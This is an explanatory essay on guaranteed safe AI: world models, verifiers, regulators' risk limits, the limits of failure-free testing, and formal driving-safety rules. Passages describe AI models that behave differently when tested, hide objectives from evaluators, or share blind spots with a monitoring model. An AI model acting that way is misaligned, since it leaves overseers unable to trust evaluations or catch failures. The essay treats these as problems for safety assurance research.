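# Guaranteed safe AI through human-legible quantitative safety guidelines

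## What a safety guarantee for an AI system is

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which people deploy an AI system only when they have a checked, quantitative statement about the harm it could do. The statement specifies a harm, an upper limit on its probability, and the assumptions under which that limit holds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

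An AI system could control part of a power grid by reading meters and line sensors, setting the output of generators, and opening and closing switches. Its developer might run it in a simulator against ten years of recorded demand, stage some emergencies, and report that no blackout occurred. This is useful evidence about the situations tested, but it doesn't quantify the risk in other situations, where a rare failure can go undetected for a long time. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated in detail over several months, but whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release.

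A guarantee would instead be that the chance of a blackout in the next 24 hours is at most p, provided that demand stays within a stated range, no more than two lines fail at once, and the sensors err by no more than a stated amount. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the paper, imagined an AI that draws up plans for power infrastructure, with a one-in-a-million chance that a plan leaves the permitted tolerances. His co-author Nora Ammann compared this with civil engineering, where an engineer can put the chance that a bridge collapses within ten years below one in a million, provided that nobody loads it with more than, say, three tons. Both figures illustrate the form of a guarantee and don't describe an existing AI system.

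### The parts of the claim

The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. For the grid, it has to define a blackout by how many customers lose power and for how long. The *risk limit* p is the largest probability of that harm that people accept. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, which here are the lines, generators, weather and demand. The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

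Engineers can prove some properties of a controller without a world model, such as that it never orders a generator above its rated output, because these properties concern only the controller's inputs and outputs. Whether a command leads to a blackout also depends on equipment and people outside the controller, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues make the world model a separate component.

The arrangement comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies systems in logic and proves properties of them. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) describes the traditional task as showing M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P", where M might be a program whose parts run at the same time and P the property that they never block one another permanently. For a system that reacts to its surroundings, engineers often add a description of the environment, which makes their assumptions explicit. *Towards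 Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification tool that answers yes or no. It usually supports a "no" with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property, and sometimes supports a "yes" with a *certificate*, a mathematical object that proves the claim and is much easier to check than to find. Guaranteed safe AI keeps this scheme but allows the answer to be a number.

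*Verification* checks that the system meets its specification, while *validation* checks that the specification and the world model express what people intended and match reality. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) phrases these in its glossary as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Suppose the grid's specification counts a blackout only when more than 50,000 customers lose supply. A controller that cuts off the same village every evening could then pass verification with a correct proof, and only validation would catch the problem.

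### Uncertainty with and without odds

A utility with decades of maintenance logs can use ordinary probability to estimate how often a power line of a certain age fails in an hour of high wind. Nobody has comparable records for a new kind of cyberattack, or for how the neighbouring grid's operators will behave once they too rely on AI. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, to which no single probability can be assigned. A world model can represent it with a set of probability distributions, and the guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

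The bound can depend heavily on which distributions the set includes. Suppose two power lines feed a city, and the lights go out only if both fail in the same hour. If each line fails with probability 0.001 and the failures are independent, the chance of a blackout is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If the engineers know only that each failure probability lies between 0.001 and 0.003, the worst distribution in the set gives 0.003 × 0.003, or nine in a million. If they cannot assume independence either, because one ice storm could bring down both lines, the set must include distributions in which the lines always fail together. The bound then rises to 0.003, or three in a thousand, which is 3,000 times the first figure for the same equipment.

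davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 post by David Dalrymple under the name he uses online, calls such sets credal sets and describes them as a way of representing uncertainty with ranges. Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains what the ranges buy. A model that claims only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without being exact, and a guarantee needs the model to be right. The price is that a very cautious model may be useless. A set that admits every conceivable distribution is never wrong and gives a bound of 1. Seshia and colleagues had already warned that a model of city traffic which allows too many behaviours would bury engineers in spurious bug reports.

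### The definition

Definition 3.1 in Dalrymple and colleagues calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. It sets three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate, a probability bound or an asymptotic guarantee qualifies, and so does any "other comparable assurance".
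3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

The second condition allows weaker guarantees than the name of the approach suggests. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example of each strength of guarantee. A plain proof might establish that two subsystems never operate at the same time. A sound bound might establish that the chance of a subsystem exceeding 15°C during its operation is at most 1%. An asymptotic guarantee establishes only that the estimate would become correct if the computation ran for long enough, and that the current estimate is, for example, 1%. This is much less useful to someone who has to decide today whether to connect the controller, because the current estimate may miss a failure that the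 computation has not yet reached. The paper grades specifications, world models and verifiers on scales of strength, and places asymptotic guarantees below sound bounds.

An appendix restates the definition in symbols. A is the set of actions, S is the set of states of the world, and O is the set of observations. Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, P(X) is the set of subsets of X, and a star denotes finite sequences.

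- A policy is a function π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). Given everything the controller has observed and done so far, and its latest observation, π returns a distribution over its next action.
- A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). Given the present state of the grid and an action, m returns a set of distributions over the next observation and the next state. If the set always has one member, this is ordinary probability; a larger set expresses Knightian uncertainty.
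- A safety specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. It assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy and model.
- A verifier is an algorithm V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). Its output is a set of numbers, such as an interval, because the exact value may be out of reach.

A guaranteed safe AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, with V(π, m) inside some permissible set. For the grid, let ψ(π, m) be the highest probability of a blackout within 24 hours under any distribution that m allows while π is in control, and let the permissible set be everything from 0 to one in a million. If the verifier returns the interval from 0 to four in ten million, the controller passes. If it returns the interval from 0 to one in a thousand, the controller fails. A controller can fail because it is dangerous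 or because the verifier could not find a tighter bound on its risk.

The formal version also allows a verifier that never stops and keeps improving its estimate. The inclusion sign printed for this case means that the estimates widen over time, which is presumably a mistake, since the paper describes them as increasingly accurate.

The symbols ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ capture only the second of the three conditions. They don't refer to the actual grid, so a model in which lines never fail would satisfy the formal definition. Checking the model against the grid is a matter for validation. The symbols also don't record who chose the permissible set, which is a political matter. Critics have objected strongly to the gap between model and grid, arguing that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that "GSAI guarantees are about a model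 of the world" but replies that any approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably satisfies its specification over n steps in the model also satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.1% over a year. Even such a small hourly error rate therefore allows a nearly 1% chance of failure over the year, far above a risk limit of one in a million.

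### What the guarantee covers

The most demanding kind of guarantee covers the AI itself. The neural network's commands must keep the blackout risk within the limit for every possible sequence of sensor readings. A guarantee can instead cover a single output. For example, the AI proposes tomorrow's schedule of generator settings, the verifier checks it, and the operator discards it if the check fails. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at the schedule or on whether anyone understands its inner workings. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues stay neutral on how developers produce the AI. One of their examples is an AI that translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires that the two programs behave alike and that the new one lacks certain classes of security holes, and the world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities.

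A guarantee can also cover a whole system with the AI as one part, such as the grid section together with its circuit breakers and a simple backup controller. Seshia and colleagues recommended this in their work on self-driving cars. The requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write down without mentioning the learned component, whereas nobody knows how to write a specification for "recognises pedestrians correctly". On the grid, a breaker that trips at a fixed current limits some kinds of damage whatever the AI orders, so part of the proof can rely on the breaker.

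Whether a guarantee is achievable depends largely on what it covers. In 2025, Song and colleagues judged that current methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. In their agenda, compiled with more than a hundred conference participants from eleven countries, they wrote that people could prove precise properties of AI-written code and of the software that surrounds or contains an AI.

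### What people have to read

A guarantee is *legible* if the people responsible for it can correctly tell what it permits and forbids. On the grid, they have to judge three things that a proof doesn't establish: whether one blackout in a million days is tolerable, whether the definition of a blackout fits what customers care about, and whether the assumptions about demand, storms and sensors hold. Dalrymple and colleagues think that putting these items on paper benefits democratic oversight. Developers in other safety-critical industries must state every premise behind their claim to meet a risk threshold, so that regulators or the wider public can challenge it.

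The proof, by contrast, may be far too long for anyone to read and may have been written by an untrusted AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that this does no harm, because even the most capable AI cannot prove a false theorem, and a proof is easy to check whoever produced it. A *proof checker* is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write one in a few hundred lines of code. Anyone who trusts that code and the machine running it does not need to read the proof.

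According to an objection in the discussion under davidad's post, people already judge formal statements badly when they are a few hundred lines long. If that is right, the specification is the weak point, because specialists can scrutinise one proof checker for years and reuse it for every proof, while each new application needs its own specification. davidad hoped that the best formal descriptions would turn out to be surprisingly compact, and pointed to Google's code, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. The comparison is only partly apt, because programmers also find mistakes by running their code, whereas a grid operator would want to find a faulty definition of "blackout" before relying on it.

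### Origins

Several research programmes developed parts of this scheme separately. Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper in July 2016 for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University, and listed modelling the environment and writing specifications among five obstacles to verified AI. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2020) proposed *autoformalization*, in which an AI learns to turn natural-language texts into statements that a machine can verify. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) credit autoformalization with since finishing a project on the prime number theorem, but the first open challenge they list is whether the formal statement is the same as the informal one. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Stuart Russell called for "provably beneficial" systems that are explicitly uncertain about what the people they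 serve want, and the principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* make realising human preferences the machine's only objective. His approach fits awkwardly with a specification that people write down in advance, but the 2024 definition makes room for it by allowing a distribution over specifications.

The Open Agency Architecture, which Dalrymple proposed in December 2022, came closest to the later framework. It had separate stages for learning a world model, eliciting what people want, planning and acting. Dalrymple hoped that a group of people could understand the whole world model as well as scientists understand existing science. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated by his programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In *The Open Agency Model*, published in early 2023, Drexler argued for dividing consequential work among AI systems with distinct roles instead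 of giving it to a single opaque agent. In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware and software that provably meet formal specifications, and called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. That November, Dalrymple, Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England and found that their agendas matched. This discovery was a key cause of their 2024 paper, according to its acknowledgements. Goldhaber and Ammann coordinated the writing, and the paper appeared in May. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that its three-part design is new. They trace it to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

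## Numerical limits on risk, and what testing can establish

A guarantee for the power grid needs a value for p, the largest chance of a blackout that people will accept. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works have had to choose such values for decades. They explain in their documents where the numbers came from and how cautiously they use them.

### Limits in other industries

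The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets lower probability limits for more severe failures. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft, the FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one that kills several people and normally destroys the aircraft. The average probability of such a failure per flight hour should be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for major failures, which may cause injuries.

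The regulation behind this guidance states its requirements in words rather than numbers. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure, however unlikely, may cause one. Engineers use the number to help interpret the words, and a calculated result up to three times higher can still pass.

British officials derived the one-in-a-billion figure while certifying Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they allowed the systems one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat the figure as a target for the accident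 rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, translate it into a 10% chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft suffers at least one such failure in 30 years.

Nuclear regulators express accident risk as a frequency per reactor per year. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor year as a benchmark for judging changes that a plant's owner proposes. A hundred reactors at that level would have about one core-damage accident per century. The NRC would not normally consider a change that adds more than 10⁻⁵ to the frequency, and it considers a change that adds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴. For large early releases of radioactive material, every figure is ten times lower. The NRC calls the lines between these regions "intentionally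 blurry" to indicate that it keeps discretion over each decision. It adds that the calculated frequencies come from approximate models and cannot by themselves determine which region a change belongs to. In an earlier paper (NRC, 1997), the agency acknowledges that its staff had used the safety goals without stating any level of confidence.

A single number cannot show how much worse a large accident is than a small one, so Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses F-N curves, which plot the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* classes an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of chemical sites, extends that point to a line on which the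 maximum frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. The limit for 500 or more deaths is therefore one in 50,000 per year. The guide also stated that HSE did not force sites to reduce a risk on the basis of this line alone.

### What a failure-free test proves

If each hour of operation is an independent trial with the same unknown failure probability p, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a failure-free run of n hours would happen only 5% of the time. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that value is about 3/n.

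A million failure-free miles therefore give only 63% confidence that a self-driving car's failure rate is below one per million miles. If the true rate were one per million miles, the car would still drive that far without a failure 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, it needs three million failure-free miles. The table applies the same formula to the FAA's limits.

| Severity of failure | Limit per flight hour | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence | Time on one machine |
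|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

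They also considered a shortcut, which was to fit a trend to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs during testing, then extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Across six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

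Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find and fix the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it fixed, so a cautious tester would have to restart the count after each repair.

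Aviation deals with this by excluding software faults from the 10⁻⁹ requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini note. For complex systems, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing, reviewing and checking requirements and designs, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. People who want AI to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion standard are therefore asking for something that aviation doesn't demonstrate for its own software. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

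Some of these obstacles are smaller for AI. Copies of a model cost less than copies of a flight computer, and a developer who could run a million simulated grids at once would finish three billion hours of testing in four months. Systems that act rarely are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, instead of ten a second, needs only 1.3 years of testing for the same ten-hour requirement, provided that each test takes a tenth of a second. An AI that proposes one generator schedule a day might qualify. But someone has to decide whether each output was acceptable, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing the output. The simulator also has to generate storms and equipment faults as often as they really happen, and any errors in the simulator become errors in the bound.

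### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers reach very small failure rates in hardware by combining parts that are individually much less reliable. Their failure probabilities multiply only if the failures are independent, and even a small shared cause matters. Suppose two controllers each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ in a given hour, and 1% of each one's failures come from a shared mistake that makes both fail at once. The probability that both fail in that hour is then about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁸ that independence would give.

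Hardware units wear out at different times, so it is plausible that they fail independently, but a design mistake is present in every copy from the start. Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by having separate teams write their own versions of a program. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify the assumption that these versions fail independently. Testing that assumption would mean observing joint failures at the very low rates in question, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

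The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its list of shared causes includes a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in the requirements. A developer who uses one language model to monitor another has a similar problem if both were trained on much the same text. Multiplying their miss rates would be hard to defend without evidence about how often they miss the same things.

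### When the bound stops applying

The 3/n formula holds only for the system tested and the conditions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. If a grid controller runs through ten mild winters without a failure, that record does not bound its risk of failure in a severe winter. Retraining the controller creates a different system, for which the old trials are at best indirect evidence.

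An attacker can also undermine the bound by choosing inputs deliberately. Suppose one input in a billion makes the controller open every breaker. A random test will almost certainly miss it, and the bound will be correct for random inputs, but someone who finds the input can then send it every day.

The formula also fails if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the trials then measure only its behaviour under test. Running more trials cannot establish a bound on its behaviour elsewhere.

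Bishop, of City, University of London, accepts that testing cannot establish the safety levels required in avionics but argues that engineers can still claim more safety than the tests alone support. They can take into account outside protections that stop a failure from becoming an accident, and repairs made after failures in service. If engineers repair every fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure, a program with ten faults fails at most ten times in its life. If only one failure in a hundred leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents is at most 0.1. This is a good argument for harms that people notice, survive and can correct, but it doesn't help with a harm that is intolerable the first time it happens.

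### Statistical bounds for language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same statistics to language models. They define a probability distribution over prompts, draw a random sample, judge the model's answers, and compute a confidence interval for the rate of harmful ones. If 3,000 prompts produce no harmful answer, the rate over that distribution is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A service that answers a billion similar prompts a day could still give a million harmful answers.

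Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this for whole conversations in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* They linked queries with similar meanings in a graph and generated conversations as random paths through it. For the worst model, the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response was as high as 70%. Few samples are enough to establish this kind of danger when failures are common, but showing that a failure is very rare takes the very large samples in the table above.

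In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to elicit a harmful behaviour. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, and the researchers used this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts are more useful to a company planning a launch than a bound of 0.1%. But they are extrapolations, like the trends fitted to software bugs, and are not guaranteed to hold if the trend changes.

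Neither method covers prompts that the chosen distribution doesn't generate, including those a determined attacker would look for. Both also depend on the judge. If an automated judge misses half of all harmful answers at random, the true bound is twice the reported one, which is tolerable. But the methods give no bound for a kind of harmful answer that the judge always misses. Proofs relative to a world model could in principle cover inputs that nobody sampled.

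### What laws and company frameworks require

Current AI rules often quantify the size of a harm but seldom its probability. California's SB-53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The threshold of 50 happens to resemble HSE's, but unlike HSE, California does not specify a frequency. The law leaves companies to describe how they assess the risk.

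The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to define measurable tiers of risk and to justify accepting the remaining risk. They have to define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The code sets no maximum probability of harm, so each company chooses the criterion it has to meet.

Companies' own frameworks are similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The framework doesn't say how many such events per year would be too many. In the terms of an F-N curve, these documents specify the size of the harm (N) but not its acceptable frequency (F).

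### Whether behavioural tests can support the claims

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing has a more basic problem than sample size. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, and compared the model access needed to produce the expected evidence with the access outside evaluators usually get. In each of their seven main cases, the usual access was too limited to verify at least one claim. They rated SB-53 among the worst. They rated Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme the best, because many of its claims concern properties that tests can measure, such as bias.

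Their main argument concerns claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during evaluation produces the same clean record as a model that never had one. Because the record is equally likely under both hypotheses, it should not change an evaluator's odds.

This conclusion depends on how well the model hides its objective. If the model revealed it once in 1,000 tests on average, 3,000 clean tests would cut the odds that the hidden objective exists by a factor of about twenty. Clean tests would provide no evidence if the model hid its objective perfectly, so the argument needs evidence about how well the models that evaluators face can hide. Seth and Sankarapu accept a version of this, and would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

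Seth and Sankarapu's title also overstates what the laws demand. A company can often comply by disclosing its procedures, and they separate legal compliance from whether outsiders can check the underlying claim. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text, and some of their ratings are judgements about what evaluators should be able to obtain.

Defenders of behavioural testing point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators routinely act on probabilistic evidence. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know comparatively well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they encounter. The software results support this reply, since nobody has measured a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ for aviation software either.

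Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These results are good for an audit but far from a guarantee. If one response in a million is deceptive, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. Outside evaluators also rarely have the access needed to run these probes. Seth and Sankarapu think secure facilities can host probes and some smaller experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full set of tests they propose.

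### Who sets the limit

HSE's point on the F-N curve came from a political decision. HSE had studied the risk to people living near the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. That judgement became the benchmark for other sites. Under the general British arrangement described in the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, Parliament defines the public's attitude to major industrial hazards, with expert advice and in consultation with those who may benefit or be harmed.

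These decisions also depend on who bears the risk. HSE sets the limit on the annual chance of death at one in 1,000 for an individual worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public, because the public has the risk imposed on it. An AI company that chooses its own threshold makes this kind of decision for people who have no say in it and may not share in the benefits.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's research programme, Ammann treats the choice as an open research problem. She wants processes for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and "quantitative bargaining solutions" that can combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known.

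The method used to combine people's risk preferences can matter as much as the preferences themselves. Suppose a grid operator would accept a blackout risk of one in 10,000 per day, and a group of residents who depend on home ventilators would accept one in a million. The ordinary average is about one in 20,000, close to the operator's figure. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, gives one in 100,000. Letting the most cautious group decide gives one in a million.

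Bargaining theory compares what each side gains relative to not using the AI at all. Suppose a loose limit is worth 9 to the operator and 1 to the residents, and a strict limit is worth 5 and 4. Adding the gains favours the loose limit, by 10 to 9. The Nash bargaining solution, the best-known bargaining rule, multiplies them and favours the strict limit, by 20 to 9. It also requires that nobody ends up worse off than without an agreement, so residents whom the AI would harm under any limit could refuse its use altogether. Whether they should have that veto is a political decision, which the formula makes explicit but does not settle.

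### False precision

Many experts doubt that numbers belong in this debate. In its discussion of nuclear risk, HSE reports the view that such estimates are too uncertain and too difficult for the public to understand. The objection is stronger for unprecedented harms, because even experts have no record of failures to work from. Extending HSE's line from 50 deaths to eight billion gives a limit for human extinction of one in 800 billion per year, which means very little. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

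The usual reply is that setting a number requires people to state their assumptions. The Concorde calculation, for example, assumed a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so anyone who thinks a modern aircraft has a thousand can see that the limit for each should be ten times stricter. Nobody can make that kind of correction to a statement that the risk is "acceptably low". HSE similarly holds that the public should have an accurate account of major industrial risks and how they are controlled.

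I find the reply convincing for limits and less so for estimates.

People can set a limit of one in a billion without any data, but estimating the actual risk requires evidence. The NRC concedes that risks missing from an analysis are difficult, "if not impossible", to estimate, and gives the influence of a plant's organisation on its safety as an example. Yoshua Bengio's proposal to have an AI estimate the probability of harm before each action faces the same difficulty.

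The FAA could not define scenarios for calculating the failure risk of emergency evacuation equipment, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. It therefore exempted that equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A grid operator could similarly set a numerical limit for line failures, for which decades of logs exist, and ban any connection that would let the AI change the settings of the protective breakers.

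## Turning a safety rule into a formal specification

Before engineers can verify a controller against a rule, someone has to write the rule in mathematics. Even a familiar driving rule leaves a lot to decide. Austrian drivers must keep far enough back to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, according to *Safety distance* on the government website oesterreich.gv.at. People can follow this rule without agreeing on how hard a car can brake or how quickly a driver reacts, but a program needs a number for each.

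### A safe distance from the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned the instruction into a formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), their mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop all of them from hitting it, so the researchers wanted a guarantee that the car never causes an accident, which is weaker than a guarantee that it never has one.

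Their definition of a safe distance describes a worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes at up to B. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, and during that time it may even be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars don't collide. With v as the speed of the car behind and u as the speed of the car ahead, the smallest safe gap is

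d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative.

- vρ is the distance the car behind covers at its initial speed before it reacts.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance it covers if it is accelerating during that time.
- (v + aρ)²/2b is the distance it then needs to stop, starting from its new and higher speed.
- u²/2B is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. The formula subtracts it because the car behind can use that stretch of road too.

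Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration during it is 3 m/s², the car behind brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The four terms are then 10, 0.4, 57.8 and 25 m, and the required gap is about 43 m. If the car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls to 38.5 m and the gap to about 24 m.

When the gap to the car ahead falls below the safe distance d, RSS requires a "proper response", in which the car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the car ahead. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and at the moment it becomes unsafe there is still just enough room for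 the response to prevent one. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the next unsafe moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the formula misses. Suppose the car behind has better brakes, so that b is 8 m/s² and B is 4 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives a safe gap of zero because the car behind needs less road to stop. But the car ahead starts slowing first, and the gap shrinks by 2.4 m before the car behind has slowed to the same speed. If the gap starts at less than 2.4 m, the cars collide, even though their final positions would not overlap. The original proof assumed that b is smaller than B, but the stated result omits this assumption.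 The definition in words was correct, and Koopman and colleagues added a formula for this case.

### The numbers behind the rule

Drivers who agree on the wording of the rule can disagree widely about the distance it requires. The gaps below come from applying the formula to two cars at 20 m/s, changing one assumption of the first example at a time.

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
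| None | 43 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Braking ahead of up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 63 m |
| Response time of 1.5 s | 83 m |
| The car ahead could stop instantly | 68 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher B makes the guarantee hold in more situations, because fewer cars can brake harder than the formula allows for, but also makes the car drive more cautiously. At the extreme, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. They argue that regulators should set the parameter values, because these determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

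The required gap varies far more once the weather can change. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps from 1.4 m to 727 m, the longest being for a car on ice following one with excellent grip. A gap of 727 m would be far too long on a dry road. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, each with its own braking limits and proof. The car then has to recognise which region it is in. If it mistakes black ice for a wet road, it can crash even though the proofs are correct.

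Regulators have mostly avoided choosing these values. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers what developers should assume about other road users. In slides about the draft, IEEE (2022) lists the quantities that need limits, including how hard the car ahead might brake, but gives the limits as symbols rather than numbers. Developers must consider behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning that it is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. This leaves plenty of room for argument. In the studies that IEEE reviewed, pedestrians had an average speed of about 1.5 m/s on a crossing and a maximum of 12.4 m/s, roughly Usain Bolt's top speed. IEEE has since added a guide to choosing the values.

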